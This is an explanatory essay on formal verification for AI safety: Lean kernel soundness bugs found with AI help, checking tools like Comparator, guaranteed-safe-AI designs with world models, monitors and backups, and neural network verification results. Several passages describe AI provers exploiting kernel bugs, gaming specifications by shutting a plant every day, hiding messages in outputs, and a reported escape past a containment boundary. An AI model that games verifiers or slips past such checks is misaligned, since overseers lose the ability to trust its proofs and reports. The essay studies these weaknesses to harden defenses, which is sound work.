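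On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes Leonardo de Moura's explanation of how this happened. When someone declares a certain kind of complicated data type, Lean's kernel builds an auxiliary type from it. The kernel dropped some parts of the declaration during this step without checking them. nanoda did check those parts, but because of an unrelated bug, it failed to verify a name elsewhere in the proof language. The "disproof" contained an invalid expression in a part that Lean's kernel didn't check, written in a form that the old version of nanoda accepted.

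Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's project to a short proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers. They had a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. De Moura stresses that the bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. Lean's normal front end would have caught the invalid expression, so the proof had to use metaprogramming to send the declaration straight to the kernel.

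Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. This is fair, though the case also shows why two kernels protect less against an attacker than against accidents. An accidental error gets past both only if they share a flaw, while an attacker can write one proof that exploits a different flaw in each.

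### What later audits found

Three days before Kumar published his project, Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, where simpler exploits were already possible.

After the Collatz case, Lean's developers examined the kernel more closely. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (August 2026) list twelve changes to the kernel and the code around it. Five of these fixed soundness bugs, which can let a false theorem through. Two of those bugs, including the Collatz bug, could also get past Lean's strictest checking tool unless the user added an independent kernel.

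Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to search for more bugs and reported three further ways to prove `False`. Lean 4.34.0 (2026) closed all three in September:

- The kernel remembered earlier comparisons in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions. nanoda caught both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from this bug.
- The kernel answered "no" to a question about a malformed expression when it should have rejected the expression. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
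- Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs, could lose count of how many times an object was in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could corrupt the official kernel. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe.

The same release requires a newer version of the library for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce false results in rare cases.

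Every kernel had at least one of these bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug but probably not the second bug on Selsam's list, while nanoda was the other way round. lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's design, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". Counting kernels therefore overstates the protection when one copies another.

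### Honest users and provers that want to pass

Some proof engineers argue that bugs like these matter more now because the users have changed. People designed proof assistants for colleagues who want a correct proof and sometimes make mistakes. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Lean users discussed a trick that produced a theorem stating `False`, for which `#print axioms` reported no axioms. One participant said that people don't usually use Lean proofs in adversarial situations, and that the most realistic abuse they could think of was academic fraud.

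ACL2, another proof assistant, lets people mark a passage as trusted, and inside such a passage they can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. This is reasonable among colleagues who use the feature sparingly and read each other's trusted passages with care, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted has no reason for such restraint if it gets the same reward for a real proof and a fake one. Public bug lists also give it many bugs to try. When the engineers wrote, the list for the proof assistant Agda had 74 closed and 9 open reports of proofs of "false".

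By May 2025, a prover from the AI company DeepSeek seems to have found a bug in Lean that let a faulty proof pass. Jason Rute explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that the proof passed in the editor, in an ordinary build and in lean4checker, a tool that rechecks a project's proofs. Lean had never added the theorem to its records, so lean4checker did not check it.

One reply is that Lean was easy to fool because nobody had made robustness a priority, and that making it robust poses no fundamental difficulty. A kernel is a small program with exact rules, so developers can keep fixing it until very few holes are left, which they can't do with a human judge. The engineers who raised the problem largely agree with this reply and consider hardened kernels one of the most promising directions for work on AI security. In the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), Lean's developers promised to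 fund more hardening, more testing and more independent checkers.

The bugs found in summer 2026 support both sides. Developers fixed each one quickly, and every fix protects all later users. But AI models found several holes in this kernel within about two months, after people had trusted it for years. Nobody can tell from the bugs already fixed how many remain. The formally verified checkers used on the Riemann proof give better assurance than any search for bugs.

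A smaller kernel would also leave less code to harden. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has a kernel of about 500 lines, compared with about 8,000 for Lean. The Collatz bug was in code for complicated data types, which HOL Light handles outside its kernel. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, draws lessons from the case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, but notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. Lean's larger kernel has advantages, such as running calculations inside proofs, and shrinking it would mean giving up some of them.

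### What each defense covers

The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter checks for less trustworthy authors. The last row of this table adds an option that Lean's developers introduced later.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Honest mistakes in the theorem's own proof | `sorry` in an earlier lemma, added axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Unfinished lemmas, added axioms, native evaluation | Programs that tamper with Lean's records |
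| lean4checker, which replays stored proofs in the kernel | Theorems that a program added without a kernel check | Disguised statements, corrupted files, kernel bugs |
| Comparator | Changed statements, forbidden axioms, tampering during compilation | Bugs in the official kernel or the sandbox |
| Comparator with nanoda | Proofs that only one of the two kernels wrongly accepts | Proofs that exploit a bug in each kernel |

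Replaying a proof in the same kernel doesn't catch a mistake if the kernel repeats it. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the affected versions of the official kernel repeated their error when they replayed one of the false proofs behind the September fixes. Kernels that independently worked out the missing piece rejected the proof.

Comparator carries out the strictest of these checks. Suppose someone wants an AI to prove `within_limit`, the theorem that the chemical plant's risk is at most 1 in 1,000 per day. Lean's *Comparator* sets out the steps:

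1. The person writes a challenge file with all the definitions and the theorem, and puts `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI writes a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof.
2. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what a malicious program can change, and exports the results in a simple format.
3. It confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical in the two exports. If the AI had changed `catastrophe` so that sensor faults were harmless, the check would fail here.
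4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list, normally Lean's three standard ones.
5. It replays the exported proof in Lean's kernel and, if the user has turned this on, in nanoda.

The permitted list should name each axiom exactly. Axiom Math offers a similar tool that also accepts name patterns, but advises against using patterns for untrusted code, because an attacker can give a malicious axiom a matching name.

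Comparator has a trusted base too. Users must trust the libraries that the challenge file imports, and they must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge. The operating system, the hardware and the sandbox also have to work, and the sandbox has a known weakness that users must block with an extra command until Linux 7.1 fixes it. With nanoda turned on, at least one of the two kernels has to be correct, but in the Collatz case neither was correct.

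People can also keep an exported proof and check it again whenever a kernel improves. This takes little time, since the official kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*. A mathematician can withdraw a theorem that fails the new check, but a safety proof might fail after a developer has released the system.

Comparator guarantees less when the person leaves a definition for the AI to fill in. Suppose the challenge asks for a safe plan as well as a proof:

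```lean
def agent : Day → Act := sorry

theorem within_limit : risk agent ≤ 1 := sorry
```

The AI can answer with a plan that stops the plant every day. The plan's risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, because attacks are then the only cause of catastrophe. The proof is valid and passes every check, but the plant never runs. Comparator's documentation gives a similar example, in which someone asks whether a conjecture is true or false and the solver answers with the conjecture itself. Lean's developers therefore require a further check, possibly by a person, on every answer of this kind.

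## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

A theorem about a chemical plant applies to a description of the plant, and a proof checker's kernel cannot verify that the description is right. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that make this description a separate component, the world model, so that people can inspect, dispute and improve it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the name. Their 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Halpern. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, count Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier plan as one member of the family. Every member has three components:

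- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces or checks a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

The specification should express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

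### How an output gets approved

The AI doesn't act on the world directly. Its output goes through these steps:

1. The AI proposes something, such as an action, a plan or a program.
2. The world model determines what could follow.
3. The verifier looks for a proof that everything that could follow is acceptable, or that unacceptable results are rare enough. The AI can supply the proof itself.
4. If there is a proof, the output takes effect. If there isn't, a simpler backup system that people already trust acts instead.
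5. A runtime monitor then compares what happens with what the world model allowed. If they differ, the backup takes over.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks what the network proposes, not how it produced the proposal. Proofs about a network's weights are a separate and harder subject. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to replace the network with ordinary code, but this design doesn't require that.

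### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose an AI has to write the rule for draining a water tank.

- World model: in each step, an unknown amount between 0 and 1 flows in. An open drain removes 2 per step.
- Specification: the level must stay below 9.
- The AI's proposal: open the drain for a step whenever the level is above 7.

The verifier needs an invariant, and "the level is at most 8" works. If the level is 7 or less, the drain stays shut and the level rises to at most 7 + 1 = 8. If it is above 7 and at most 8, the drain opens and the level ends at 8 + 1 − 2 = 7 or less. A tank that starts at 8 or below therefore stays there forever. In Lean, with whole numbers for simplicity:

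```lean
def nextLevel (level inflow : Nat) : Nat :=
  if level > 7 then level + inflow - 2 else level + inflow

theorem stays_at_most_8 (level inflow : Nat)
    (start : level ≤ 8) (bound : inflow ≤ 1) :
    nextLevel level inflow ≤ 8 := by
  unfold nextLevel
  split <;> omega
```

If the AI had proposed opening the drain only when the level was above 8, the proof would have failed, because the drain would stay shut at exactly 8 and the level could reach 9.

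If the true inflow is 3, the drain removes 2 from level 8 while 3 flow in, so the level reaches 9 and the tank overflows. The theorem still holds, and every kernel would accept it, because it only covers tanks that satisfy `bound`.

The model's second weakness is that it records the level only at the end of each step. When the tank is at 8, even an inflow of 1 raises the level to 9 partway through the step if all of it arrives before the drain removes anything.

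### World models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | Machine-generated causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full |
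| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The tank model is at level 3. An engineer can read all of it, but nobody has derived it from physics.

A useful model only has to allow for everything the real system can do, even if it can't predict what will happen. Such a model is a sound overapproximation. The tank model permits any pattern of inflow between 0 and 1, without assigning probabilities to the patterns. This is called nondeterminism, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for modeling people, since no readable model could predict a person accurately. For example, a model of a control room could let the operator press any button at any time.

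To make this exact, write R(x, a) if the real state x matches the model state a. For the tank, x might include the position of every water molecule, while a is only the level. Leaving probabilities aside, the model is sound if three things are true:

- Every possible starting state of the real system matches a starting state of the model.
- If R(x, a) and the real system can go from x to x′, the model can go from a to some a′ with R(x′, a′).
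- An unsafe real state matches only unsafe model states.

Any real path to disaster then has a matching path in the model, so a proof that rules out the matching path also rules out the real one.

It's easy to make a model sound by allowing more possible behaviors, but this can make the model useless. If the tank model permits an inflow of up to 3, it covers the flood, but no drain rule can pass because the level could rise by 1 per step even with the drain always open. The disagreement about guaranteed safe AI is largely about whether people can find models of important systems that are wide enough to be sound and narrow enough to prove something.

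### Proofs about models and claims about machines

The worry that a proof covers only a model predates AI safety. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that, for this reason, any attempt to guarantee how a program will perform must fail. He reasoned that one can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process. People can learn about physical processes only through experience, which never gives certainty.

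Fetzer's argument drew angry letters, which the logician Jon Barwise sorted through in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Some critics had replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. Barwise agreed with Fetzer that a theorem about a model isn't a theorem about the machine, and called confusing the two the "Fallacy of Identification". But all applied mathematics has this gap, he argued, and people still have good reason to rely on the mathematics when the model fits. He thought models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and know how they work.

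This answers Fetzer well, but it offers less support for modeling things people didn't build, such as the human body or the economy.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more practical objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks using a world model just shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather do threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

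Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps with the tank, where a plumber could look at `inflow ≤ 1` and object. It helps less if the model has a million lines and an AI wrote most of them. Someone also has to do threat modeling to find out what the world model should include, so the two don't compete.

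### Physics, biology and missing data

Other critics doubt that anyone could build models of the systems that matter most. Biology has nothing like a complete set of rules, and simulating it from the bottom up takes enormous effort. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

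Defenders have three main replies. The first is that a proof can put bounds on a system's behavior without simulating it. For example, without friction, a weight on a spring of stiffness k has constant total energy E. When the weight is a distance x from its resting point, the energy stored in the spring is ½kx², which can't exceed E. The weight therefore never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long it swings and wherever it started.

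The second reply is that physicists already know the basic laws that govern everything on Earth that matters here. This is probably true but doesn't help much, because engineers measure the behavior of concrete rather than derive it from particle physics, and they use different approximations for different purposes. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in such approximations as an open problem. Also, no known quantity limits the behavior of a brain or a large neural network as neatly as energy limits the behavior of the spring.

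The third reply is that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are easy. For example, they could feed the tank through a pipe too narrow to carry more than 1 per step. The assumption about the inflow would then depend on the pipe's width, which anyone can measure, instead of on a weather forecast. This is the most convincing of the three replies, but it works only for systems that people can design.

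Both sides of the debate over guaranteed safe AI often use bridges as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. A proof assistant could check that a new design follows the engineers' rules. However, those rules come from experience as well as theory, and the 0.4% failure rate was observed rather than proved. Bridges also don't face an adversary searching for a load that would break them.

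Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. They argue that if the AI can predict the world well enough to take it over, people can build a model good enough to stop it. But proving safety is harder than attacking, because the proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works. Proving that software has no exploits is harder than finding one for the same reason.

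Some defenders accept a narrower scope, recommending the approach for well-understood, non-chaotic systems such as power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. This is sensible, but it has frustrated critics, who see advocates cite powerful general AI to argue that the work is urgent, and closed, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible.

### Watching for a wrong model

A runtime monitor can catch some errors in the world model. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with a few extra springs. Nobody had proved how accurate this was, but a monitor could compare the ball's real path with the simulated one and switch to a simpler controller if the two paths diverged.

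The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Some critics overlook this condition when they object that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor.

The harder problem is that the monitor may detect an error in the model too late for the backup to act. If the inflow to the tank jumps to 3 when the level is 5, the level rises to 8, the monitor detects a rise that the model ruled out, and the backup can shut the inlet. If the jump comes at level 7, the level is already 10 when the monitor takes its next reading. The backup must also be able to handle conditions that the model failed to predict. A backup that only opens the drain, for example, could not keep up with an inflow of 3. In some systems, simply switching off the controller is unsafe, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup that can bring a self-driving car to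 a safe state.

### Specifications

The levels for specifications are:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to state |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks recognize some human concepts |
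| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, each of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context |

"The level must stay below 9" is a level 3 specification, as are most that engineers use now, such as "the robot does not hit anything". Rules about harm or deception would need a higher level. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the causal definitions of harm as a starting point but acknowledge that harm has disputed edge cases. They also warn about replacing harm with something easier to measure, since a capable system may find harmful ways to satisfy the substitute.

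Even a simple rule can leave out a lot. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is the rule that a lock opens only with the correct key. A robot arm that takes the key from the owner's pocket and opens the lock with it doesn't violate this rule.

Indirect harm is even harder to rule out. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and triggers an unknown bug. Proving that the program never damages anything else requires a description of everything else it could reach, while proving that it does its own job correctly requires only a description of the program. The problem is worse when an AI talks to people, because it might find arguments or emotional appeals that exploit weaknesses psychologists haven't discovered. Nobody knows how to write a specification that forbids this.

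The usual reply is to avoid such specifications by giving the AI a bounded task. A power-grid controller needs limits on voltage and load, not a theory of human values. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can also help. Nobody can define "recognizes pedestrians correctly" for every possible image, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is fairly easy to define in terms of positions and speeds.

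I find this reply persuasive for the power grid.

This approach helps less with the problems alignment researchers worry about most, because a system with such a narrow task has little opportunity to deceive or persuade anyone. Even a narrow output can carry a hidden message to its readers, which is one reason some defenders of the approach also want proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one.

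### Backup controllers

A backup controller can make the specification easier to meet. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still keep the system safe after the AI's next action, rather than that the AI will always behave safely.

In the tank, let the backup be the rule that opens the drain above 7. From any level below 9, this rule keeps the level below 9, because a level of 7 or less rises to at most 8, and a level between 7 and 9 falls. An AI that wants to keep the tank as full as possible can now do what it likes, as long as the next level is sure to be below 9:

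- At 7.5, the AI wants to leave the drain shut. The level can reach at most 8.5, so the verifier allows it.
- At 8.5, the AI wants to leave the drain shut again. The level could reach 9.5, so the backup takes over and opens the drain.

The AI keeps the tank fuller than the backup would, and this requires no proof about how the AI chooses its actions. The verifier checks one step ahead, and the proof about the backup covers every later step. Both the check and the proof still assume that the inflow is at most 1.

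This design needs a state from which a simple controller can recover. Tanks, aircraft and power grids often have one, but it's much less clear what the backup would be after an AI has published dangerous instructions or persuaded someone to do something.

### Verifiers

The scale for verifiers is the longest:

| Level | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1–2 | Improvised tests, then standardized ones |
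| 3 | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4–5 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses, then to its internal states as well |
| 6–7 | Searches that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 8 | A search with a known limit on how much it has missed after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

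Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people can rely on a small checker instead of reading the proof. The tank theorem reaches level 10.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI used to be the effort that formal verification requires. *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, a seminar announcement from March 2026, mentions functions in a cryptography library that can take a human expert days to verify. A small model, GPT-5-mini, reproduced only 17 of 65 Lean proofs from that library. But stronger provers can now formalize whole research papers, so this objection is much weaker. Critics had mostly expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help as much with world models and specifications, where no kernel can reject a wrong answer. The new provers haven't settled that question.

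### How small risks add up

A proof can cover an unlimited number of steps, but confidence in the world model usually can't. Suppose that in each step, whatever happened before, the model is wrong with probability at most ε. If a policy provably meets the specification relative to the model, then Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it does so in the real world for n steps with probability at least

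(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1/1,000 and one step per hour, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 hours and less than 0.02% after a year. The actual probability of safety can be higher, because a tank won't overflow every time its model is slightly wrong. But to guarantee a 99% probability of safety for a year, ε would have to be below about 1 in 870,000.

No proof can supply this number, because it describes how well the model fits the world. Supporting it with 95% confidence from observation alone would require about 2.6 million error-free hours, or roughly 300 tanks watched for a year. Even then, the estimate would hold only if next year resembled this one. An attacker would make the estimate less reliable by looking for the conditions under which the model fails, so those conditions would no longer occur at random.

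Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes the proof easier and gives people a chance to correct the world model. But dividing a year into weeks doesn't reduce the total risk if each renewal relies on the same faulty world model.

### The DNA synthesizer

DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Provably safe infrastructure would stop them at every stage. The design software would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and the synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety.

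Hatfield-Dodds says this requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in a human body does, and predicting how a new molecule will behave there could require quantum chemistry. Other critics add that a sequence could do harm in several ways, and that a full proof would have to rule out all of them.

Defenders reply that an overapproximation can be enough. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. With this conservative model, one would also reject some useful gene therapies.

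The idea makes the problem much smaller, but the proof would still depend on reliably predicting how pairs of proteins interact. The proof would also cover only one route to harm, so "cannot enter human cells" is a narrower claim than "safe for humans". The idea's defenders admit that the full scheme is beyond current abilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues include a broad and a narrow version. In the broad version, an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit, which requires a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. In the narrow version, the synthesizer "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". If that means refusing any sequence that matches a fixed list, the software needs no model of biology. This version would reach level 5 for the world model, 3 for the specification and 9 for the verifier, and programmers could probably write and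 verify the software now. The theorem would not cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

Either version also needs evidence that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof, because the manufacturer could have made a mistake or someone could have tampered with the wiring. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. Critics expect that people would also have to keep inspecting the hardware, so they couldn't check the proof from a distance.

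### Demonstrations since 2024

The clearest results so far are about software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI completed 82% of vericoding tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Yao's agents later did much better on a different set of Lean tasks. An earlier talk by Tegmark with the same title describes a smaller experiment closer to his original plan. His group trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its learned method as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly.

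On the scales above, these results reach level 9 for the verifier and level 3 for the specification. Their theorems hold for every input, so they don't require a model of the program's surroundings, but they also don't cover what happens in those surroundings.

*Containment Verification* (2026) puts a verified boundary around an AI agent. The proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions, so it holds whatever the AI does and however capable it is. Dafny checks that the code at the boundary follows the specification. The verifier is again at level 9 and the specification at level 3. The world model is closest to level 3, because people wrote down which events cross the boundary, and the guarantee assumes that these events match the system's real effects. Such an assumption failed for the package registry in the July escape.

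Progress on world models has been more limited. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes models written as programs that people can read and check directly. In its planning experiments, the same program serves as both the model and the real environment, so the two can't differ. These models would be at level 3, but only for worlds that someone can specify completely. In physical systems, the difference between model and environment is the main difficulty.

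Most models that AI developers call "world models" are trained predictors, which puts them at level 1. *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why better prediction alone isn't enough to establish safety. A model may learn that collisions are more common in fog without representing how fog affects a car's sensors, or when conditions differ from those in which engineers tested the car. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and reaches the same conclusion.

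Researchers have started to combine learning with proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites learned models with measurable error, which would be an important step beyond level 1, but it presents agents that learn fully verifiable world models as a goal for future research. Level 4 looks further away. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research direction and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". The British research agency ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* covers tools for writing formal models and applications in which to test them.

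## Proving properties of neural networks

Most designs for guaranteed safe AI check a neural network's outputs without proving anything about the network itself. Some researchers prove theorems about trained networks, and proofs of local robustness have become routine. Local robustness at a particular input means that no small change to that input changes the network's answer.

Proving robustness matters because someone can often make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. A 32 × 32 pixel color image has 3,072 color values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images, too many to check one by one.

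### Bounds on a tiny network

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). Its score is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.4

and it answers "stop" if the score is above 0. The two neurons cancel, so the score is always 0.4 and the answer is always "stop".

The simplest way to prove this is with interval bounds, which give each neuron a lowest and a highest value. If x is between 0 and 1, so is each neuron's value. The difference between the two neurons could then be as low as 0 − 1 = −1 or as high as 1 − 0 = 1, which puts the score between −0.6 and 1.4. This range is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim because it includes negative scores. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x, so they allow one neuron to be 0 while the other is 1.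 This imprecision usually grows from one layer to the next.

A zonotope keeps track of the dependence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as the set of points reached by starting at a center and moving along each of a set of directions by any amount from −1 to 1. Here x = 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1. ReLU doesn't change nonnegative numbers, so both neurons are also 0.5 + 0.5e, and their difference is exactly 0.

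Zonotopes lose precision when a neuron's input can be either negative or positive. Suppose x is between −1 and 1. The graph of ReLU bends at 0, so a zonotope can only enclose it in a straight band, from 0.5x to 0.5x + 0.5. In the zonotope, each neuron's output can be anywhere in this band regardless of the other's, so the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, the score is between −0.1 and 0.9, and the proof narrowly fails.

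Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases. Both neurons are 0 when x is at most 0, and both equal x when x is at least 0. Neither case has a bend, and the score is exactly 0.4 in both. On a larger network, a tool computes bounds for each case and splits the case again if the bounds don't prove the property. It also searches for a counterexample, an input that changes the answer. Given enough time, this method can prove or disprove the property for any ReLU network, but n bends can lead to 2ⁿ cases.

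### The 2026 competition

An annual competition called VNN-COMP compares these tools on the same problems under time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool called α,β-CROWN won. It uses linear bounds, adjusts their slopes to make them as tight as possible, and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

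| Network | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16 but left many unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how far the input can move, how many neurons have a bend within that range, and which other functions the network uses. Transformers multiply their internal values together, which is harder to bound than ReLU. However, the transformer benchmark excludes problems that a simple method could solve, so the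 comparison exaggerates the difference. Its transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of images correctly.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, on a task where ordinary networks exceed 95%. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN can prove that the label is correct and stays correct when each color value changes by up to 2/255. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

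### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and got full marks. The extra 77 proofs may be real, but the competition can't confirm them because it accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The benchmark's creators had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers counted as incorrect.

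Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was found to be wrong. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, gave none. This is a good record for AI-written software, but it shows only that nobody found a mistake in Vibecheck's answers.

Proving that a whole verification tool is correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because mature tools are large and complex. The alternative is what Necula and Lee did with packet filters: the tool writes out a proof, and a much simpler program checks it. The VNN-COMP organizers hope to require such proofs eventually. (Tools already have to supply their counterexamples.)

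The checker has to be trustworthy too. The verification tool Marabou produces proofs, but its built-in checker is an ordinary C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Researchers have since developed certified checkers, which come with proofs of their own correctness.

*TorchLean* (2026) brings this kind of checking into Lean. A developer defines the network in Lean, and TorchLean checks interval and linear bounds from outside tools against that definition. This guards against a certificate that is valid for a slightly different network, such as one that pads its inputs differently. The proof does not cover the fast code that runs the network.

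*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier that takes a simpler approach, which was practical to verify in full using Dafny. The certifier first computes how quickly a network's scores can change as the input changes. Suppose moving the input by a distance d can shrink the gap between the two highest scores by at most 4d. If the gap is 0.5, no change of size 0.1 can alter the answer, because the gap shrinks by at most 0.4. The certifier does the slow calculation once per network and then only a quick comparison for each answer.

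Rounding can make a theorem proved about a network false of the network that actually runs. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. If they prove that a score is just above 0, the processor might still compute a score below 0 because of rounding, depending on the order in which it adds the terms.

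Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the constraints exactly, and the organizers ran the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the result didn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software. A developer can avoid the problem by proving the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but then someone has to bound that error too.

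### Compact proofs

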